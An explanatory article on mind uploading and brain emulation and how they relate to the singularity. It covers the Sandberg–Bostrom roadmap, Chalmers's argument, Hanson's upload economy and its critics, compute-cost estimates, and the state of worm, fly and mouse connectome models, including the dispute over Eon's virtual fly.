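# Mind uploading as a route to the singularity: its relation to AI and why people want it

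## What is mind uploading, and what is the singularity?

Mind uploading is a proposed way of moving a person's mind into a computer. A machine would scan the person's brain, software would turn the scan into a working model, and a computer would run the model. If the procedure succeeded, the model would remember the person's life and respond to events much as the person would. Nobody has uploaded a human being or yet knows how to. Writers on the future often discuss uploading together with the singularity, a period of technological change so fast that people living before it cannot foresee what comes after. They usually expect the singularity to follow from superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks.

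Mind uploading means emulating the brain of one particular person, with that person's memories and character. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Whole brain emulation is the broader term, covering the emulation of any entire brain, whether a fly's or a person's. Blackford and Broderick note in their essay collection *Intelligence Unbound* (2014) that some people say "downloading" instead of "uploading", while others prefer "whole brain emulation". The running emulation of a person is called an upload, or an "em" by the economist Robin Hanson, who has studied what an economy full of them might look like.

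### From brain to program

The standard technical account is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a "roadmap" from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It divides the work into scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and running the result.

To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into blocks and image each block slice by slice. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a nerve cell, can be 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or less across, so the roadmap proposes a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. In 2008 only electron microscopes could achieve that resolution, and they reveal little about a cell's chemistry.

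Software would then have to correct distortions in the images, fill in lost data, trace each fibre through the stack and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. The complete map of neurons and connections is called a connectome. To simulate the brain, the modeller also needs to know how strongly each synapse acts, what type each cell is, and the rules by which neurons and their connections change with experience. For example, biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by 1986, but 22 years later Sandberg and Bostrom still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically.

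Running the model takes memory, processing power and fast links between processors. It also takes a simulated or robotic body and an environment for that body to move in, because a brain depends on a constant exchange of signals with both.

### A generic brain, one brain, a person

Many models imitate what a brain does without working as it works. Sandberg and Bostrom draw the line formally. Take a system whose state *x* changes by a rule *f* in response to inputs *I*, and whose outputs *O* depend on its state:

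x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, *simulates* the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if, in addition, *F* equals *f* apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states, so that both the inner steps and the results match. No brain model could meet this standard strictly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until the two systems diverge. The roadmap therefore suggests requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The model's behaviour would then be indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

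An AI system trained on a person's diary is an imitation model rather than an emulation, because it uses words and records to answer as the person would, without any brain scan. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. If asked about it, the language model would probably make something up, while an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

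People often confuse three kinds of brain model that start from biology. A simulation of a generic brain is based on what biologists know about a species. A simulated human brain of this kind might fall asleep and wake up like a real one, but it would have nobody's memories. An emulation of a particular brain starts from a scan of that brain, and it succeeds if its activity resembles the original's more than any other brain's. The owner of an emulated pet, for example, should be able to recognise the animal. Uploading a person means emulating their brain in this way, but most people who want it also hope that the upload will have experiences and be a continuation of themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom list both as criteria for success but decline to examine them, saying that they are poorly understood and hard to test.

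A simulation of a generic brain is easily confused with an upload of a particular person's. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, took the European Union's Human Brain Project as a sign that emulation was near, then asked whom to upload first. But that project planned to build its virtual brain from standard blocks, beginning with a column of rat cortex, so the model would not reproduce any particular person's brain, however large it grew.

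### Slicing the brain or replacing it

Most technical proposals assume destructive scanning, which slices or dissolves the brain so that the original does not survive. A living brain is hard to scan in enough detail, partly because it moves. In cats, each pulse of blood shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and breathing shifts it further. Magnetic resonance imaging is the only non-invasive method that Sandberg and Bostrom considered possible even in principle, but the drift of water molecules limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, which is more than a thousand times too coarse.

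Gradual replacement is the best-known alternative, and the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic description of it in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, measures the activity of the outermost layer of brain cells and programs a simulation of that layer. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, the patient tests the simulation by pressing a button that switches between it and the tissue, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the dead layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a machine. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, a web page by the software engineer Joe Strout, gives the surgeon billions of nanometre-scale fingers. *Mind Uploading*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2014), describes a version in which tiny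 robots each learn to imitate a single neuron and then take its place.

Gradual replacement is attractive because there is no moment at which the patient obviously dies. It is harder to engineer than scanning a brain by taking it apart, because the equipment has to read a living, changing brain and connect to it at the same time. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that anyone who could do that could also do the destructive scan, so they do not expect gradual replacement to come first.

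Both methods discard the biological material and keep only its organisation, so the hope of surviving as an upload depends on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. If consciousness is instead essentially biological, an upload might talk and act exactly like the patient but experience nothing. Chalmers leans towards functionalism because nobody has found a difference in principle between neurons and silicon that would explain why only neurons could be conscious. He is undecided about whether a conscious upload would be the same person.

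### Three meanings of "singularity"

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of "some essential singularity" that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities, including designing machines, could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected the first such machine within the twentieth century. The argument assumes that each generation can keep finding improvements, and it does not establish how fast they would come. Good thought that people would need to understand more about the brain, or about human thought, before they could build the machine, which would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".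 Its design would be inspired by brains in general rather than copied from a particular person's brain.

For the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, what matters is the loss of foresight. Once technology creates minds greater than ours, existing models of the future stop working, much as an animal's experience would be no guide to human history. Vinge said it would be surprising if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and listed four ways it could come about:

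- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Uploading is not on the list. Vinge cites *Mind Children* only for the growth of computing power and for an estimate of when hardware would match the brain. He comes closest to discussing uploading towards the end of the essay, when he mentions a time "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", but he is describing life after the singularity and doesn't suggest that such copying would cause it.

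The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a third meaning in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In his version, people merge with their technology until the distinction between human and machine intelligence no longer matters, which he expects around 2045. Uploading fits this picture as one more step in a merger already under way.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes the core meaning of "singularity" to be Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not the pace of change also keeps accelerating. Keeping the two terms separate is clearer. An intelligence explosion is a process in which intelligent systems design better ones, which then design still better ones. A singularity is the period of unforeseeable change that this process, or something else, might cause. Uploads could in principle cause a singularity without designing anything, simply by being numerous and fast.

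### From Moravec to the 2008 roadmap

The idea of replacing the brain bit by bit is older than computers. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal suggested that swapping an organic brain cell for a synthetic one would not interrupt consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a computer stores citizens' minds between lives. *Mind Children* presented a technical version of the idea to general readers. A year later Ralph Merkle published a report on how to map a whole brain with electron microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom regard it as the first careful analysis, and it predicted that such a map was "only a few decades away".

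The discussion broadened during the 1990s. Hanson examined the economics of copyable minds in 1994. In 1995 Eugene Leitl sketched a procedure that begins by freezing the brain and cutting it into blocks less than a millimetre wide. The novelist Greg Egan explored what it might be like to wake up as a copy. Hanson, Merkle and Leitl all attended a two-day workshop held by the Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007, which led to the roadmap. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, has since set up a group to revise the roadmap.

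The roadmap's central question is how much detail a model needs. It distinguishes eleven levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mental functions, brain regions, or the average activity of neurons |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the cell membrane |
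| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7–9 | Proteins, gene activity and the internal layout of cells |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum interactions |

Modelling the brain at levels near the top of the table requires a deep understanding of what the brain is doing, while levels near the bottom require enormous computing power. An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, though two participants thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that a model at one level can leave out the details below it. Programmers can ignore the individual electrons in a chip because only the logic they carry affects the result, but a model of turbulent water cannot ignore small eddies because they shape large ones. Zanichelli and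 colleagues, writing 17 years after the roadmap, say it is still unresolved which biological details matter.

The roadmap's best-known claim is that one can copy a brain without understanding all of it, much as a clerk can copy out a text in an unfamiliar language. Given a database of the parts and the local update rules, thought should emerge from the running model whether or not anyone can explain how. Sandberg and Bostrom qualify this by saying that researchers need some understanding to know which data to collect and to tell whether the copy works. Emulation still differs from Good's project, which depended on learning how thought works. Because emulation didn't depend on this, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that it had a well-defined goal at a time when nobody could say how far AI was from success.

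Moravec saw uploading from the start as an answer to AI. *Dualism Through Reductionism* presents it as a solution to the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines will overtake us. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) complains that a long life loses much of its point if we spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. In this account, machines bring about the singularity and uploading lets people keep up. Feygin and colleagues instead put emulation first. They call it "inevitable" that whole brain emulation will lead to superintelligence, partly because an emulation would have a perfect memory, but they do not explain why a faithful copy of a human brain would not forget things as the original does.

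The relation between uploading and AI is unsettled. Uploading might be a branch of AI research, a way for people to live with the results of that research, or a rival route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It is also unclear why people want uploading. Moravec did not want to be left behind, while Sandberg and Bostrom mention "digital immortality", and a person could easily want one without the other.

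## How could uploaded minds bring about a singularity?

An upload would start out no cleverer than the person it copied. Uploads could bring about a singularity only through things that engineers can do to a program but not to a biological brain. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two examples, running the program faster and copying it repeatedly. Engineers might also edit it. A large population of fast copies could then work on building better computers for themselves.

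### Faster, more numerous, altered

A faster computer runs the same brain model in less time. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) takes 1,000 times human speed as typical for a working upload. At that speed, an upload would finish an eight-hour shift in 29 seconds and experience a thousand years in one calendar year. It would reason faster but no better, and everything around it would seem to slow down. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) points out that ordinary computers would feel sluggish, and that the Earth would feel bigger because messages would seem to take so long to arrive. A mathematician would gain almost the full factor of 1,000, but a chemist would spend most of the extra time waiting for reactions to finish.

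Copying an uploaded mind saves the cost of raising and training more people. Each copy starts work with all the skills of the original, so training one mind is enough to produce any number of skilled workers. But the copies all think alike, which Hanson expects to hold them back in creative trades.

An employer could select the best workers without understanding the brain, by scanning many people and copying whoever does the job best, but editing uploads requires at least a little understanding. Hanson imagines crude edits, such as the software equivalent of a mood-altering drug, which an experimenter could try on an upload before restoring the saved state and trying something else. Nobody can run such a well-controlled experiment on living people. Even so, *The Age of Em* allows for only a limited set of useful "tweaks", because it assumes brains would still be poorly understood. Chalmers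 puts more weight on editing, and describes scanning a brain and then enhancing the result as one way for people to match the speed and capacity of machines.

The feedback begins when uploads design the chips that they run on. Chalmers calls the result a "speed explosion" and traces the idea to the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that two years of design work, as the designers experience it, always doubles the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and so on:

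2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, speed would have passed every finite limit. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would end the process before then.

Factories would slow it down much earlier. If building each generation of chips takes six months, computer speed can't double in less than six months, however fast the designers think. Even so, after ten years the computers would be about 4,000 times faster than at the start.

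### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

A faster mind is not necessarily a more intelligent one, and Chalmers's main argument concerns intelligence. It distinguishes human-level AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from "AI+", which is more intelligent than any person. Superintelligence is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

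1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

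Chalmers uses emulation to support the premise that there will be human-level AI. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that the emulation would be human-level AI. Critics have disputed each step. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computer could emulate human thought, while John Searle and Ned Block held that an emulation might have no mind.

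Chalmers answers Searle and Block by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. A system that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it has experiences. He replies to Penrose and Dreyfus that if brains rely on a process that ordinary computers cannot reproduce, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same process. This preserves the argument for human-level AI but weakens the case for uploading as a route to the singularity, because such a system might be much harder to copy and speed up than a computer file. The argument for human-level AI does not depend on emulation, because Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too.

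For the step from human-level AI to AI+, Chalmers requires that people reach human-level AI by an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning qualifies, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Sexual reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that it doesn't qualify because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children.

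Copying a brain fails the test for a similar reason. Better scans and models make the copy more like the original, but improvement stops once the match is good enough. A faster computer doesn't help, because Chalmers stipulates that extra speed does not count as extra intelligence. He writes that emulation "on its own is not clearly a path to AI+", and some other method would have to supplement it.

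Chalmers thinks that emulation would probably help people find that other method. Uploads working at high speed or in large groups could do the research, engineers could modify the emulated brains, and scientists could study them to learn how thought works. The case for modification is that an experimenter could inspect and change any variable in the model, then undo the change. But an engineer who has copied a brain without understanding it won't know what every variable does, and so will struggle to improve it.

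The final step, from AI+ to superintelligence, is Good's argument, which tacitly assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers makes this assumption explicit and calls it the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

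Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but finds the thesis plausible because small differences between people can have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Even with diminishing returns, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed, as with uploads, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

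Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to a singularity are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans), or AI+ might decide not to build its successors. Uploads would have the same reasons to hesitate as people do, but if employers could choose which uploads to copy, they could pick those that did not hesitate.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* describes an upheaval that doesn't require AI+. In his scenario, computers become powerful enough to run a brain while programmers still can't write human-level AI, so human labour is still valuable and uploads can supply it.

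Suppose an upload works as a contract lawyer and does not mind whether she has copies. An investor offers to lend a copy of her the money to buy its own computer. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on a lawyer's wages, after repayments. The copies then face the same choice. Copying continues, and the extra lawyers push wages down, until wages reach the lowest income that any of the copies would accept. Even if most uploads refuse, a few willing ones can fill the profession. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

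This process also selects for values. Investors prefer to lend to capable uploads who will accept a hard life, so those uploads multiply. *The Age of Em* estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages fall to within roughly four times the cost of renting an upload's hardware and supporting utilities. Most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals. Biological people can no longer compete for most jobs and have to live on investments. Those who have investments live comfortably. The 1994 essay advises readers to diversify their assets.

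Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains why such an economy would grow quickly. Today factories can make machines faster than society can produce skilled workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. In a textbook model where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. When factories can make workers as well, the economy can grow as fast as factories can duplicate their output, even without new inventions. Hanson therefore thinks growth would come mainly from copying uploads, and that running them faster would add little.

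Hanson estimates the growth rate in two ways. The first is based on how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. Some 3D printers can make half their own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. The second extrapolates from history. According to *Brain emulation economies*, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and lately every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about a month. *The Age of Em* uses one month as its working estimate, which means the economy would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

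The historical method relies on only two past jumps in growth. On these rounded figures, farming made growth 250 times faster and industry made it about 67 times faster. A third jump in that range would give a doubling time of between three weeks and almost three months.

A world like this would have a singularity without an intelligence explosion. It may not fit Vinge's definition, because Hanson claims to foresee much of it. In *The Age of Em*, he uses standard economics and physics to predict how uploads would work, vote and fall in love. He expects the era to last only one or two calendar years, and *If Uploads Come First* makes no projections beyond the point where human-level AI becomes affordable or engineers learn to redesign minds substantially.

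### Objections to the growth figures

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) calls the growth estimate Hanson's "single craziest claim". He says the printer example ignores hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, scarce natural resources and any essential task that uploads do badly. Humans would have to do those tasks at human speed. Caplan gives the historical pattern almost no weight compared with the fact that most fantastic claims are false. He would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

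Caplan predicted in a second Econlib post (2016) that the world economy will never double in a single year. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this amounted to calling molecular nanotechnology impossible, and asked what bottleneck better technology could never remove. Yudkowsky is right that today's bottlenecks need not be permanent, but Hanson's estimate is supposed to follow from present-day manufacturing plus uploads, and it is much weaker if it also needs nanotechnology.

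The chip industry's growth provides a rough check on Hanson's forecast, because chips are the capital that uploads would need most. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a data analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Jason Li found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every nine months. The industry can draw money, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy, yet Hanson's forecast requires the economy as a whole to grow about nine times faster than AI computing capacity did. Uploads would relieve the shortage of skilled workers, but they wouldn't make concrete set or chips move through a factory any faster.

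It is also unclear what the growth would consist of. Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's first post, asked what the uploads would produce and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to survive, which for uploads means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications. The doubling would therefore come from a growing population of uploads paying for its own upkeep, and biological people would benefit only as its landlords and shareholders.

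Caplan doubts that humans would keep their property for long if uploads were as human as Hanson supposes. A fast upload population passes through many generations in one calendar year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of it happening within the year would be around 40%, according to Econlib. Hanson had argued in 1994 that groups who live and trade together rarely attack one another. His example was that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Caplan expects employers to copy the most docile workaholics they can find, who would pose no serious threat. That would undermine much of what Hanson says about the uploads' private lives but leave the argument about wages intact.

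### What an upload would cost to run

Hanson's scenario depends on cheap copies. In 2026, an analyst of brain emulation estimated that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of AI computing power. An upload running on 20,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost $40,000 an hour and could run at up to about five times human speed. These are one person's rough figures, and the analyst says that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations.

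This estimate lets us calculate how much thinking the world's AI chips could support. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. If Li's growth rate of 2.6-fold a year held throughout 2026, about 42 million would be running by the end of that year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown at a similar rate since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year. Renting one percent of the 2026 total, or 420,000 chips, would cost about $7.4 billion a year.

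| Chips per upload | Uploads on 420,000 chips | Person-years of thought per year at human speed | At five times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 10 | 10 | 52 |
| 20,000 | 21 | 21 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 42 | 42 | out of reach |

A person-year is a year of life as the upload experiences it, including any sleep. The last cell cannot be achieved because each chip would have to handle twice as many neurons as in the row above and could not finish its calculations in time. Under the analyst's assumptions, 420,000 chips could yield at most about 180 person-years a year, however engineers divided them up.

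One percent of the world's AI chips would therefore add the equivalent of a small company. All of them together would support about 2,100 uploads, which at five times human speed would do as much thinking as 10,500 people. The number of chips is not growing fast enough to change this quickly. *Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project AI 2027, projects 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and one percent of those could run 50 uploads.

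The result depends heavily on how much detail the neuron model needs. The analyst started from a model in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that divides each of 86 billion neurons into five electrical compartments and recalculates them, along with 170 trillion synapses, 10,000 times per second. That takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 98% of them for synapses. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so most synapse updates have no signal to process. If the software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, the total falls by a factor of 10 to 50. But if behaviour depends on chemical processes that the model leaves out, simulating them would raise the total again.

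After that saving, the bottleneck is memory. The strengths, connections and recent history of all the synapses take up about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the brain takes more than 40,000 chips. The figure of 20,000 assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the upload behaves, which nobody has shown for a model this detailed.

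This also makes the chip count an imperfect guide. H100-equivalents compare chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform and ignore memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Li's index of capacity for running AI agents grew faster, by a factor of 4.6. It also reflects the size and speed of a chip's memory, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Using 4.6 instead of 2.6 would raise the number of uploads from 21 to about 37. That is probably too high, because the index also gives weight to low-precision arithmetic that may be too coarse for modelling a brain.

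Hardware design limits how fast an upload can run. All the chips must finish one step of the simulation before any of them can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) per step, and the arithmetic takes 11. At ten times, they have only 10, which is too little time for the arithmetic. At 100 times, a step would have to finish in about the time a signal takes to cross the network and return. The largest simulation the analyst cites, a 2024 model of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, ran about 120 times slower than a real brain. Hanson's uploads, at 1,000 times human speed, would need very different machines, and *The Age of Em* assumes hardware specialised for emulation.

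A model that needed less computation would change the economics considerably. At $2 per chip-hour, an upload could match the cost of a $200-an-hour professional only if an hour of its thought took no more than 100 chip-hours. The analyst's central case takes 4,000, even at five times human speed. Better memory alone would not close this gap, because the arithmetic for the neurons, excluding the synapses, takes about 2,300 chip-hours. The simulated neurons would have to be simpler, and the analyst suggests that a model without separate compartments might need only a hundredth of the computation.

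In 1994, Hanson illustrated the scenario with a brain model that needed 10¹⁵ operations a second and 10¹⁵ bits of memory. About 1,600 H100s could hold a model of that size, so one percent of the world's AI chips could run about 270 uploads. Each upload would use only a small fraction of its chips' processing capacity, leaving room to run it faster. If the chips could exchange signals quickly enough to run it at 16 times human speed, each hour of thought the upload experienced would cost about $200. At that price, Hanson's contract lawyer could begin to find work, provided that AI was not already doing the job for less.

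## How close is human brain emulation, and will AI get there first?

No laboratory has emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. Biologists have mapped the complete wiring of the worm's nervous system and the fruit fly's brain, and models based on those maps reproduce some of the animals' behaviour. In mice and people, the largest detailed maps cover about a cubic millimetre of brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, as of September 2025, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

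An emulation needs a wiring map and recordings of how the neurons behave in a living animal. Mapping is ahead of recording because dead tissue stays still for as long as imaging takes. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole brain, in about ten worms | About 150 |
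| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Over 70,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or under a millionth of the brain | Hundreds |

The largest recordings of animal brain activity rely on a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Microscopes usually sample the glow 1 to 30 times a second, which is too slow to catch every electrical pulse.

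### The worm, 40 years after its connectome

The first worm connectome took 15 years. The team's computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. The map combined parts of five worms. Later maps of individual worms showed that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

A worm's wiring does not fully predict where its signals go. In 2023 researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not follow the mapped wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation accounts for them.

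The most complete model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does. But the model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only this one behaviour. It also cannot learn to seek out a smell it has encountered with food, as a real worm can, because its connection strengths never change.

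Another approach is to train a neural network on recordings of neural activity without modeling the biology. One team used pooled data from 284 worms to predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that extending this to two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### The fly

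The fruit fly provides the best evidence that a wiring map can predict behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection between two neurons is:

strength = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × W

The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second, which the team inferred from the chemical the first neuron releases. *W* is the same across the entire brain and was the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

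Shiu's team then compared the model with experiments on real flies, for example by silencing the same neuron in both. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. Most concerned feeding and antenna cleaning, whose circuits biologists already knew well, so the score may not hold for the rest of the brain. The model's neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out hormones and the direct electrical junctions between cells. Real flies, by contrast, remember being rejected by a mate, and even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left.

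### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Futurism reported that the company hopes to emulate a mouse brain next and eventually reach human scale.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how engineers connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated fly body that other researchers had published. When virtual dust settles on the fly, the program activates touch neurons in the brain model, and the activity spreads through the connectome. The program reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. It converts their activity into simple instructions, such as "walk forward" or "turn", and the cycle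 repeats every 15 milliseconds. Separate controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Eon calls the model's visual activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

The brain model therefore selected from a few actions that other software could already perform. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them, according to the essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. The essay argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video by making the fly groom when dusty, eat when it finds sugar and otherwise walk.

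Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment. They connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might make Eon's fly walk too. Benjamin Cowley, who also models fly brains, suggests using random wiring as a control. Brunton's result means that lifelike walking is no evidence that the connectome contributed much to Eon's fly, though it doesn't prove that the connectome contributed nothing. Shiu's 164 predictions are better evidence, because the team checked them against living flies.

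Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report on the field. Its web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), discloses that Shiu owns equity in Eon.

Andregg argued in defence that uploading comes in levels. If so, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, and so is any model that uses a real brain's wiring. Eon's fly also combined a brain map, a visual model and a body scan from separate projects, so it did not copy any individual insect. Carboncopies responded to the episode by calling for agreed definitions and criteria for success.

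### Fish, mice and human tissue

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can use a microscope to record activity across almost the whole brain. The ZAPBench project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Researchers are also mapping the wiring of the same fish, and Zanichelli and colleagues expected the map to be published about a year after their report. With both sets of data, modellers could test how well they can predict a vertebrate's brain activity from its wiring.

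In 2025 no model covered a fish's whole brain using its real wiring. One model uses the wiring of about 3,000 neurons from a single larva, and it correctly predicted how neurons that control eye position respond in 20 other larvae. Another controls a robot fish that can hold its place in flowing water by sight alone, but each unit in the model represents a population of neurons.

The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same brain. Software found 523 million synapses there. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 axons in this block, which contains about 120,000 neurons. A model from the Allen Institute simulates a column of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons. It responds to moving stripes much as a mouse's cortex does, but its wiring follows statistical rules instead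 of a map of one animal. Researchers later found that its electrical currents didn't match real recordings, and had to adjust its connections.

A mouse brain is also too deep to record completely. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can't make out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down. A mouse emulation will therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure, and modellers can learn to do that only in smaller animals, where they can check their inferences.

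The largest human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Imaging about a cubic millimetre produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and software identified some 16,000 cells. Experts had fully corrected only 104 of those cells in the first release.

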